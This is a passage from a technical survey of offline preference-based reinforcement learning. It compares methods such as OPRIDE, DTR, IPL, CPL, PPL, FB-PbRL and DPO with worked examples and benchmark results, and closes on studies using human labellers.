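The penalty helped considerably on bin-picking, but the average over the 24 Meta-World tasks in the paper's appendix fell slightly, from 35.6 without the penalty to 33.4 with it. The effect on individual tasks ranged from a large rise on sliding a plate (4.9 to 37.3) to a large fall on pushing an object around a wall (74.8 to 3.4).

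One possible reason for the failures is that the penalty favours behaviour on which the models agree, whether or not that behaviour accomplishes the task. If ten labels leave the models uncertain about every successful push, a strong penalty will steer the policy towards more familiar behaviour. The models can also agree on a wrong reward. In the feeding example, every member of the ensemble could learn the signed distance, since it fits almost all the labels, and $\sigma$ would then be small where the reward is most misleading.

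An adversarial method does not need an ensemble to measure uncertainty. Hyungkyu Kang and Min-hwan Oh's APPO (2025) treats learning as a game between a policy and a model that tries to make the policy look bad while still fitting the labels. Such games have the general form

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\Big\{J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]+\lambda L(r)\Big\},$$

where $L(r)$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labels. This is a tractable relative of FREEHAND's planning against the worst plausible reward. In the example with two actions, the opponent can lower the rare action's value from 0.9 to 0.4 at little cost, because few labels bear on it. Lowering the common action's value by the same amount would contradict many labels. The method therefore addresses reward error itself, including errors on which an ensemble would agree, provided the opponent's class of rewards contains the correct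 alternative. Kang and Oh prove a bound on the number of samples it needs if the archive covers trajectories well enough, and report performance comparable to existing methods rather than a clear improvement.

### Discounting uncertain values

OPRIDE leaves the rewards alone and shortens the policy's horizon where the value estimates vary. For each recorded step in a training batch, it computes the variance of the action values across the ensemble, and then uses

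$$\hat\gamma(s,a)=\begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{small}} & \text{if the variance is among the highest } m\% \text{ of the batch,}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Yang and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma_{\text{small}}=0.7$ and $m=30$, with an ensemble of two. If the next state has an estimated value of 10 and the immediate reward is zero, the action is worth 9.9 with the usual discount and 7 with the smaller one.

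The correction affects only future rewards. Suppose the rare action's estimate of 0.9 comes entirely from a reward one step later. The smaller discount factor then lowers it to 0.64, which is still higher than the common action's 0.6. If the reward comes two steps later and both steps have a high variance, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the choice changes to the common action. If the 0.9 is the immediate reward, the correction does not change it.

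The rule is also pessimistic only when the values are positive. A next state worth −10 contributes −9.9 with the usual discount and −7 with the smaller one, so the smaller discount makes the uncertain action look better. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 in their analysis, but with a reward learned from preferences, the user would have to choose an offset that keeps the values positive.

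In the fairest comparison of the two remedies, which uses random queries for both, the smaller discount beat the reward penalty on six of the seven tasks in the table. The paper's appendix gives a wider gap, 93.3 against 53.4 on bin-picking, but its figures for the smaller discount include the effect of OPRIDE's choice of queries, while its figures for the reward penalty are identical to those for PDS with random queries.

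Performance depends on the settings more than the paper suggests. Yang and colleagues describe it as robust to $\gamma_{\text{small}}$, yet on bin-picking the score ranged from 70.9 to 93.3 for values between 0.5 and 0.95. When they varied $m$ between 10 and 50, the score ranged from 71.4 to 93.3. The chosen settings gave the best result on all four tasks in both tests, but someone with a new archive and no true reward could not tune them this way. A version in which the discount falls gradually as the variance rises did about as well.

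The discount rule does more than keep the policy close to the data, because it also responds to reward errors that make the value functions disagree. But it cannot distinguish an uncertain reward from a value that is hard to estimate for other reasons, and it discounts the same share of each batch regardless of the reward model's accuracy.

### Using the returns of recorded trajectories

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example of a policy that goes wrong even though every step it takes is in the archive. Recorded runs lead from state 1 through 3 to 5, from 1 through 4 to 6, and from 2 through 4 to either 5 or 6. The best route from state 1 is through 3 to 5, but the reward model overrates the step from 4 to 5, giving it a reward of 3 instead of 2. An algorithm that stitches recordings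 together then selects the route from 1 through 4 to 5, which no recorded run took. Excluding unrecorded actions would not help, because both steps of this route were recorded.

The DTR method relies partly on the learned returns of complete recorded runs. It uses a Decision Transformer, a network trained to predict the recorded action from recent states, recent actions and the return still to come in that run. When given a high target return, the network imitates runs that had one. In the example, the choice is only between the two runs that start at state 1, and the network correctly follows the one through state 3.

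Pure imitation of this kind would give up most of the benefit of stitching, so DTR adds a value function. The policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ is the error in predicting recorded actions and states, and $\hat a_i$ are the policy's own actions. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to imitate and then increasingly to seek high values. When acting, DTR requests five different returns, from half to twice the best in the archive, and takes whichever proposed action has the highest $Q$.

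DTR also rescales each reward model's rewards before averaging them. Tu and colleagues found that their models gave different steps almost the same reward, which makes it hard for a policy to learn which steps are good. Rescaling after averaging would also widen the differences, but it would magnify errors in the average.

With crowdsourced human labels on nine walking and running datasets, DTR averaged 82.9, relabelling followed by IQL averaged 73.3, and a Decision Transformer alone averaged 67.5. The IQL results come from another paper, so differences in implementation may contribute to the gap between IQL and DTR. A similar method that also combines a Decision Transformer with a value function reached 78.3, so this combination accounts for a good part of DTR's gain. Keeping the weight on the value function constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6, and removing the rescaling lowered it to 80.3.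 On two datasets where a simulated hand turns a pen, the Decision Transformer alone did best.

DTR addresses one form of reward error, in which the rewards of individual steps are wrong but the errors cancel over a complete run, so the run's return is still right. It does not help if the reward model gets the return of the whole run wrong. The final choice by $Q$ also reintroduces some of the stitching errors. Tu and colleagues prove a performance bound for a different algorithm, which plans against the least favourable reward. They leave combining this kind of planning with DTR to future work.

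### Training only on the labelled clips

Optimal reward labelling (ORL) does not train a reward model, so it does not extend rewards from labelled clips to unlabelled ones. In *Optimal Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the rule from *Binary Reward Labeling*, which gives each step of a preferred clip a reward of +1 and each step of a rejected clip −1. They prove that these rewards fit the preferences best when rewards must lie between −1 and 1, each pair has one label and clips share no steps. Under these conditions, raising any reward in the preferred clip or lowering any in the rejected one reduces the loss, so every reward ends up at its limit. An ordinary offline algorithm then learns from the labelled clips alone.

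On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, ORL with CQL scored 91.9, against 43.1 for a reward model with CQL and about 86 for the true reward. This makes sense because half the data come from an expert and half from a mediocre policy. In random pairs, an expert clip is compared with a mediocre one half the time and usually wins. The rest of the time it is compared with another expert clip and wins half of those comparisons. Steps in expert clips therefore receive about +0.5 on average and steps in mediocre clips about −0.5, which is enough to tell the two policies apart. On the more varied Hopper medium-replay data, ORL scored only 32.0, against 76.7 for the true reward.

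ORL does not extrapolate to unjudged clips, so it avoids extrapolation errors but cannot learn from those clips. With a tenth of the labels, its HalfCheetah score fell to 64.8, whereas using the true reward on the same clips still gave 83.7. ORL also leaves credit assignment unsolved, because it gives every step of a clip the same reward.

### Comparing the remedies' scores

Baseline scores vary so much between papers that a reported improvement may not come from the remedy. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the standard pipeline of reward model, relabelling and IQL scores 91.0 in figures cited by Tu and colleagues, but 48.2 in the experiments of Xu, Suresh and colleagues. On Hopper medium-replay, the scores are 87.1 and 32.2. PRC scores 78.4 and 47.0 on the two datasets, above the weaker baselines but well below the stronger ones. The stronger baselines used a few thousand human labels and the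 weaker ones a million scripted labels, so a lack of labels cannot explain the weaker scores. Network design, reward scaling and training settings probably matter at least as much as some of the remedies.

On sweep, the smaller discount with random queries scored 28.7, about the same as the 29.0 for the zero-reward control. On push-wall, Preference Transformer with the reward penalty scored 3.4, far below the 81.9 for zero reward. It is unclear which algorithm the zero-reward runs used. If the comparisons are still valid, the smaller discount on sweep only undid the harm from a bad learned reward, and the penalty on push-wall increased the harm.

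## Experiments that train a policy without a separate reward model

Some methods fit the policy, or the value function used to train it, directly to the preference labels without a separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) make the main argument for this in *Inverse Preference Learning*. Learning a reward and then training a policy on it can involve up to four separate networks, and errors in the reward pass into the value estimates and then into the policy. Each network also has settings to tune, and deciding when to stop training the reward model usually takes extra labels. Methods that also drop the value function avoid another source of instability, because a value network learns partly from its own estimates and its errors can compound.

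A separate reward model has some advantages. Once fitted, it can label any number of recorded steps without further human work, whereas a method that learns only from labelled clips ignores the rest of the archive. Users can plot the model's output along a recording and may notice that it rewards the wrong thing. A policy trained directly on preferences shows which actions the robot will take, but not which outcomes the labellers preferred. Users can also reuse the reward model when the archive grows or a better offline algorithm appears.

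### Searching for a preferred trajectory

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Beyond Reward* that a single number per step can't convey enough about what people want. Their method, OPPO, instead uses an encoder network to describe each recorded trajectory by a vector $z$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions given the state and $z$. This part of the training uses the whole archive and needs no labels.

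The labels serve to find a point $z^*$ that represents the trajectory people would like best. OPPO adjusts both $z^*$ and the encoder to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\|z^*-z^+\|-\|z^*-z^-\|+m,\;0\big)\Big],$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected trajectories and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, a $z^*$ at distance 2 from the preferred trajectory and 3 from the rejected one gives a loss of zero. If the distances are the other way round, the loss is 1.5, and training moves $z^*$ towards the preferred trajectory. The robot finally acts according to $\pi(a\mid s,z^*)$.

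On nine D4RL walking and running datasets with scripted labels, OPPO's policy averaged 79.7 when given $z^*$ and 64.7 when given the vector of the best recorded trajectory, so the search found a vector that worked better than the best recording's. A Decision Transformer averaged 75.9 with a learned reward and 79.4 with the true one. OPPO's lead over the Decision Transformer with the learned reward comes entirely from the three Hopper datasets, where OPPO averaged 94.4 against 80.5. On the other six, the learned reward did slightly better, at 73.6 against 72.4. Each dataset had only three runs, and Hopper is also the robot for which Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward could match the true one.

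OPPO used 50,000 labels in these experiments. With 500, its Hopper average fell to 83.6. It also lacks a value function, so it has no explicit mechanism for stitching.

### Writing the reward in terms of the value function

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) keeps the value function and removes only the reward network. Rearranging the recursive definition of an action's value gives the reward that a value function implies:

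$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

If an action has a value of 5, the next state has a value of 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is 1.04. IPL puts $r_Q$ into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of $\hat r$ and adjusts $Q$ to minimise

$$L(r_Q)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big],$$

where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels. It then updates $V$, for example by the rule that IQL uses, and repeats the two steps so that $Q$ fits the preferences and also describes an increasingly good policy.

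The second term, a penalty on the implied rewards, compensates for the missing offset. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100, so without the penalty the values can keep growing. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on Hopper medium-replay and from 59.9 to 4.9 on Walker2d medium-replay. The penalty also applies to unlabelled steps, so behaviour unlike any labelled clip tends to receive an implied reward near zero.

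On eight datasets with human labels, IPL's scores average 79.2. Preference Transformer, with more than ten times as many parameters, has the same average. Hejna and Sadigh's own version of the standard pipeline, with a plain-sum reward model and IQL, averages 83.7, so removing the reward network did not improve the average score. It did make results more consistent, as the standard deviation between runs averages 4.8 for IPL and 8.2 for that pipeline. On five Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted labels, success rates average 41 per cent for IPL and 44 per cent for the standard pipeline. With 4,000 labels, IPL averages 63 per cent and the standard pipeline 60 per cent.

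IPL still depends on value learning, which Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge can make it less stable than training on a fixed reward, because the implied reward changes while the policy is learning. Anyone with $Q$ and $V$ can still compute the implied reward and inspect it.

### From the regret model to a supervised loss

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the value function too. Their method, CPL, starts from the regret model, written with the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, the negative of an action's regret. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function and $\zeta^+$ and $\zeta^-$ for the preferred and rejected clips, the model is

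$$P(\zeta^+\succ\zeta^-)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\zeta^+}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\zeta^-}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Fitting $A^*$ directly is difficult, because not every function is the optimal advantage for some reward. CPL avoids this by slightly changing what counts as optimal. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a weight $\alpha$. In each state, the best policy then maximises

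$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. The maximum itself is the value of the state, $V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, so dividing by the sum of the exponentials is the same as dividing by $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$. Therefore

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{or}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

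Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0 and $\alpha$ is 1. The state's value is $\log(e+1)$, or 1.31, and the better action has an advantage of −0.31. That action's probability is 0.73, and the logarithm of 0.73 is also −0.31.

The last step is to substitute this expression into the regret model and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a network $\pi$ to be trained:

$$L_{\text{CPL}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\zeta^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\zeta^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

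The loss contains no rewards or values, so training is ordinary supervised classification. For example, suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected clip 0.2 and 0.3. The product is 0.20 for the preferred clip and 0.06 for the rejected clip, so the predicted probability of the observed answer is $0.20/0.26$, or 77 per cent.

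This form also determines the offset, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must sum to 1, which rules out adding a constant to their logarithms. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited labels that follow the regret model.

With a finite set of labels, the policy can also move probability to actions that no recording contains without changing its predictions. If it halves all four probabilities in the example, the products become 0.05 and 0.015, and the prediction is still 77 per cent. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected clip's sum of log probabilities by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is 0.80 for the original policy and 1.24 for the one with halved probabilities, so training favours the policy that keeps its probability on recorded actions.

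Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. A scripted labeller ranked the clips by estimated regret, as CPL assumes people do. They report that CPL beat a reward model with IQL on five of the six tasks when the policy saw the robot's state and each clip appeared in only one comparison. With camera images and the same kind of labels, the two methods were about level on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

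Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 human labels per dataset, so they trained another network to predict preferences between whole clips and used it to label many more pairs. The policy is therefore trained on any pairs this network mislabels, even though the network does not assign rewards to individual steps. CPL averaged 84.8 across four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, compared with 80.1 for the reward model with IQL and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. It did well on three of the four but scored only 48.3 on Walker2d medium-replay, where the reward model with IQL scored 71.6.

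### When it matters who produced the clip

CPL scores an action by assuming that optimal behaviour follows it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should instead reflect the policy that produced the clip:

$$\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the behaviour policy and $Q^\pi$ the return that it would go on to achieve. Ignoring $\pi$ treats every clip as the work of an expert.

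The robot on the narrow beam shows the resulting bias. Stepping onto the beam is worth 1 for a policy with good balance and −0.8 for a clumsy one. If walking round is worth 0 for both and labellers judge by these values, they prefer the beam 73 per cent of the time in clips from the skilled policy and 31 per cent of the time in clips from the clumsy one. In an archive with equal numbers of clips from each, they prefer the beam in 52 per cent of comparisons. A method that doesn't account for the two policies would treat the beam's outcome as a matter of chance and rate the beam hardly better than walking round. Cho and colleagues use the term likelihood mismatch for this error, in which the fit attributes differences between policies to chance in the environment.

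Their correction separates the quality of an action from the quality of what followed:

$$-\text{Reg}^{\pi}(s,a)=\underbrace{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}_{\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)}-\underbrace{\big(Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)}_{\alpha\,\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;\,s,a)}.$$

The first part is CPL's score. Cho and colleagues prove that the second part equals $\alpha \bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the discounted sum of KL divergences between the behaviour policy and the optimal policy over the states the behaviour policy goes on to visit. In the beam example, this term accounts for a loss of 1.8 from the clumsy policy's later steps, and stepping onto the beam keeps its value of 1.

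Their method, PPL, trains a policy in place of $\pi^*$, as CPL does. To estimate $\bar D$, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of $\pi(a\mid s)$ to the trained policy's probability for the same action, and averages this over the next few recorded steps. This requires the behaviour policy's probability for each recorded action. Training then also moves the trained policy towards the policies that produced preferred clips and away from those that produced rejected ones.

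When the behaviour policy was not recorded, Cho and colleagues assume that each clip came from a deterministic policy that always takes the actions shown. The correction then depends only on the new policy's probabilities for the later actions in the clip, so CPL in effect counts those actions again. Because the correction ignores differences in operators' skill, it cannot separate bad luck from bad execution. In their experiments, the assumption reduced performance only slightly when the recordings came from policies of similar skill, but much more when they mixed policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. It therefore works least well on pooled archives, which most need a correction.

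PPL's results with the true policy labels are averages over six Meta-World tasks. "Dense" means the labeller compared every pair of clips, and "sparse" means each clip was in only one comparison.

| Recordings and labels | Imitating preferred clips | Reward model with IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Similar policies, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
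| Mixed policies, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL did worse than imitating the preferred clips in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, which contrasts sharply with the original results. Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues, so CPL may depend heavily on clean labels. PPL beat the reward model in 14 of the 24 combinations, but much of its lead comes from one task, picking objects from a bin. Without that task, the lead is between 0.7 and 4.5 points. As in the PRC experiments, the scores are the best each method reached during training.

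These results may not test the theory directly, because the scripted labels came from the critic of an expert policy. Such a critic normally estimates what follows under expert behaviour, not under the policy that made the clip. Human labellers face a related difficulty, because they see only the clip and would have to guess how the policy that made it would have continued. The plain-sum model avoids this problem because a clip's total reward does not depend on which policy produced it.

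If an archive at least identifies the operator or program behind each run, one could train an imitation policy for each source and use its probabilities in PPL. These estimates would replace the false assumption that the policy is deterministic, but errors in them would affect the correction.

### Learning where behaviour leads before using preferences

CPL and PPL learn mainly from labelled clips, whereas FB-PbRL uses the unlabelled archive first. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind OPRIDE) introduced the method in June 2026. FB-PbRL builds on the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state and action under a given policy. If a robot reaches a spot after two steps and stays there, with $\gamma=0.9$, the measure for that spot is $0.81/(1-0.9)=8.1$. A reward of 1 there and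 0 elsewhere therefore gives the starting action a value of 8.1. Once the measure is known, an action's value under that policy can be calculated for any reward function by summing the rewards, weighted by the measure.

There are too many states to store these numbers, so a forward network $F$ and a backward network $B$ approximate them:

$$M(s,a;s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s',a').$$

The vector $z$, typically a few hundred numbers, specifies a task. For a reward $r$, $z$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the archive, and the action values are $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. Training on recordings without rewards thus produces a policy for each $z$.

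Preferences then select a member of the family. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B$. If these features are uncorrelated and equally scaled over the archive, which training encourages, the weights are $z$ itself. Writing $B(\zeta)$ for the average of $B$ over a clip and rescaling for clip length, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(z^{\top}B(\zeta^+)-z^{\top}B(\zeta^-)\big)\right].$$

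With $B$ fixed, this is a convex function of $z$, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The method is free of a reward model only in the narrow sense that it avoids training a large reward network on a few labels. It still computes a reward for every step, $z^{\top}B(s,a)$, which a user could inspect.

The search may find a $z$ unlike those of the recorded clips, and the networks are inaccurate for such a $z$. A fine-tuning stage therefore alternates between adjusting $z$ to fit the labels and retraining $F$, $B$ and the policy around it.

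Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The recordings came from agents that explored without any task, and a scripted labeller compared 2,000 pairs. The table gives average returns over the four tasks in each domain, recalculated from the individual task results because two of the paper's printed averages do not match them. OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE are two-stage methods.

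| Domain | OPPO | OPRL | CLARIFY | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 250.7 | 276.4 | 271.5 | 313.4 | 423.7 | 621.8 |
| Walker | 247.5 | 253.8 | 248.9 | 232.5 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 569.3 | 631.1 | 602.9 | 378.7 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| PointMass | 24.2 | 337.5 | 317.8 | 102.3 | 69.1 | 570.9 |

Fine-tuned FB-PbRL leads clearly in every domain. CLARIFY did no better than OPRL in any of them.

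Skipping the reward model seems to explain only part of the lead. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the pretrained networks but fine-tuned them with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. This version averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. On Cheetah and Walker, it kept at least 60 per cent of the gain over the best two-stage method. Learning about the archive before using the labels seems to matter more. The comparison also doesn't include the two-stage methods' offline algorithm trained on the true reward, so these methods' low scores could reflect difficulty with exploratory recordings as well as bad rewards.

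The method needs few labels. On Quadruped, in a variant that drew pairs from only 400 clips, reducing the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by about 10 per cent. However, the method still needs an archive that covers the behaviour relevant to the task. One PointMass task requires the robot to reach the bottom right corner, which seldom appears in the archive, and fine-tuned FB-PbRL scored 6.2 on it while CLARIFY scored 78.2. Pretraining takes additional time, but the representation can be reused for many tasks, and fine-tuning on Walker overtook the best two-stage method within about an hour.

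### Coverage when fine-tuning language models

Language models provide the most studied case of learning from preferences without a reward model. A prompt $x$ is the starting state, a response $y$ is a complete trajectory, and people compare two responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model $\pi$ on

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

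where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which clips are one step long and start from the same state. The alternative, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the same labels and then trains $\pi$ on responses that it generates itself, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

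Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the two approaches need different coverage. DPO needs $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to stay below some constant $C$ for every policy and every response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible 50-token responses, so if any policy is allowed, $C$ must be at least that large.

The reason is the same leak of probability seen in CPL. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives two equally good responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. DPO's implied reward for a response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If this reward is 0.1 too low for both responses, the difference between them is still correct, so the loss does not change. But with $\beta=0.1$, each probability falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the remaining 0.63 goes to the third response, whose quality is unknown.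 The KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is then infinite.

RLHF would detect this, because the model would generate the third response during training and incur the penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence stays below $2R/\beta$. RLHF then needs coverage only for policies within that bound. This condition is weaker but can still be demanding, since a policy with a small KL divergence can make some responses exponentially more likely than before.

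Moving probability away from both recorded responses can be correct. Song and colleagues give an example in which a model represents three responses by shared features, and the third response, which is the best, is missing from the data. Suppose the second response lies halfway between the other two, all three start with a probability of one third, and labellers prefer the second to the first. Training on this preference can teach the model that the third response's features are good, changing the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both recorded responses become less likely, including the preferred one, and the model correctly favours the third. Without suitable shared features, nothing ensures that the extra probability goes to a good response.

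HyPO, a proposed compromise, trains with DPO on the labelled data and adds a KL penalty on responses that the model generates, which need no labels or reward model. In 2024 experiments on summarising posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4 per cent when trained with DPO. Its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, still won more often than HyPO. The models and the judge are now old, but the coverage argument does not depend on them.

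A robot limited to recorded data cannot use this remedy directly. A language model can generate a response without acting in the outside world, but a robot would have to act, or rely on a learned model of its environment, to find out what happens when it follows its policy.

Song and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty can ever reduce the requirement to coverage of the best policy alone. Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Audrey Huang, Wenhao Zhan and colleagues also proposed in 2024, changes the penalty. It replaces DPO's implied reward with

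$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

If $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produce one response equally often, and a second response has an implied reward $10\beta$ higher, then the second is about 22,000 times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with DPO, but only about 9 times as likely with the added term. This gives the policy much less room to exploit an overrated response that is rare in the data. Like FREEHAND's guarantee, this one depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, but the method only changes DPO's loss and needs no search over plausible rewards. The guarantee also assumes that differences in implied reward are bounded for all candidate policies, which rules out the leak to a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces.

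Song and colleagues assume that the labelled responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Public preference datasets often contain responses from other models, so the denominator of the relevant ratio is an unknown mixture, as with a pooled robot archive. The step-level guarantees of Jia and colleagues and of Ren and Xie help little here, because the step-level and trajectory-level ratios are equal when the state is the whole text so far.

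## Studies with human labellers and real-world data

Most experiments so far have used a scripted labeller, which compares two clips by adding up the benchmark's hidden reward for each. A script answers instantly and costs nothing, and researchers can use the same reward to score the finished policy. But people make mistakes, judge some clips to be equal, change their minds and care about things that no benchmark measures. The few studies with human labels suggest that people can teach simple tasks about as well as a script can. They provide much less evidence about preferences that conflict with the benchmark's reward, and hardly any about real recordings.

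### What a scripted labeller leaves out

To test methods against less perfect answers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed a scripted labeller that imitates several human failings. It prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\sigma^1)-G(\sigma^2))}},\qquad G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $H$ the length of the clip. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistent the labeller is, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it short-sighted, so that the end of a clip counts more than the beginning. With $\gamma=0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65 per cent of the weight. The labeller can also skip a query when both clips are poor, declare a tie when the returns are close, or reverse its answer by accident 10 per cent of the time.

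Accidental reversals are equally common on easy and hard pairs, whereas errors in the Bradley–Terry model become rarer as the difference in return grows. With $\beta=1$, the model's labeller chooses wrongly 48 per cent of the time if two returns differ by 0.1, but only 0.7 per cent of the time if they differ by 5. Suppose clip A is clearly better than B, and B is clearly better than C. With 10 per cent reversals, people prefer the better clip in each of the three pairs 90 per cent of the time. In the model, 90 per cent corresponds to a difference in return of 2.2. But if A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, A is 4.4 above C and should be preferred 99 per cent of the time, so no set of returns fits all three pairs.

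Lee and colleagues tested one type of labeller failing at a time on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Performance often fell when the labeller could give wrong answers. Ties and skipped queries hurt performance much less, and on a four-legged robot they led to better policies than perfect labels did. Label smoothing, a standard way to make a model less confident in its training labels, did not help with wrong answers. The agents learned online, receiving labels on their new behaviour as they trained, so the results may not apply to learning from a fixed archive.

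All these simulated labellers judge behaviour by the benchmark's reward and differ only in how reliably they do so. People may judge it differently. For example, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) told crowdworkers comparing two-legged robots to prefer one that walks normally over one that slips or hops on one leg, even if the second travels further. A script that mainly rewards speed would often choose the second robot. Adding random errors to the script's answers cannot reproduce this disagreement, because people who follow the instructions always choose the first.

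Labellers can also disagree with each other. If 60 per cent always prefer a fast delivery to a gentle one and 40 per cent always prefer the gentle one, the Bradley–Terry model fits a difference in return of 0.4 in favour of speed. It would fit the same difference if every labeller had a mild preference for speed and chose the fast delivery 60 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises the learned reward will always choose the fast delivery, despite the 40 per cent of labellers who prefer the gentle one.

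### Six people and a maze

Shin and colleagues recruited six participants to teach two tasks, reaching a goal in the medium maze and circling the open maze counter-clockwise. To avoid delays between answers, each participant first labelled 100 random pairs for the medium maze. They then trained each policy on 15 of one participant's labels, chosen at random or by one of the active query rules. They also trained policies on 15 labels from the pooled 600.

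"Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences over Recorded Behaviour" highlights a score of 122.6 on the medium maze, obtained with pooled human labels on pairs chosen by disagreement. The true reward scored 134.6. The result is meaningful because constant rewards scored only about 30 to 35 on this maze. One participant's labels on randomly chosen pairs did slightly better, at 123.2. Across the six participants, the average was 119.7 with random pairs and about 118 with pairs chosen by disagreement. In the earlier experiments, where a script labelled pairs without error, 15 labels gave about 109 with random pairs and 122 with disagreement, after conversion to the same scale. The human labels were therefore not obviously worse than the scripted ones.

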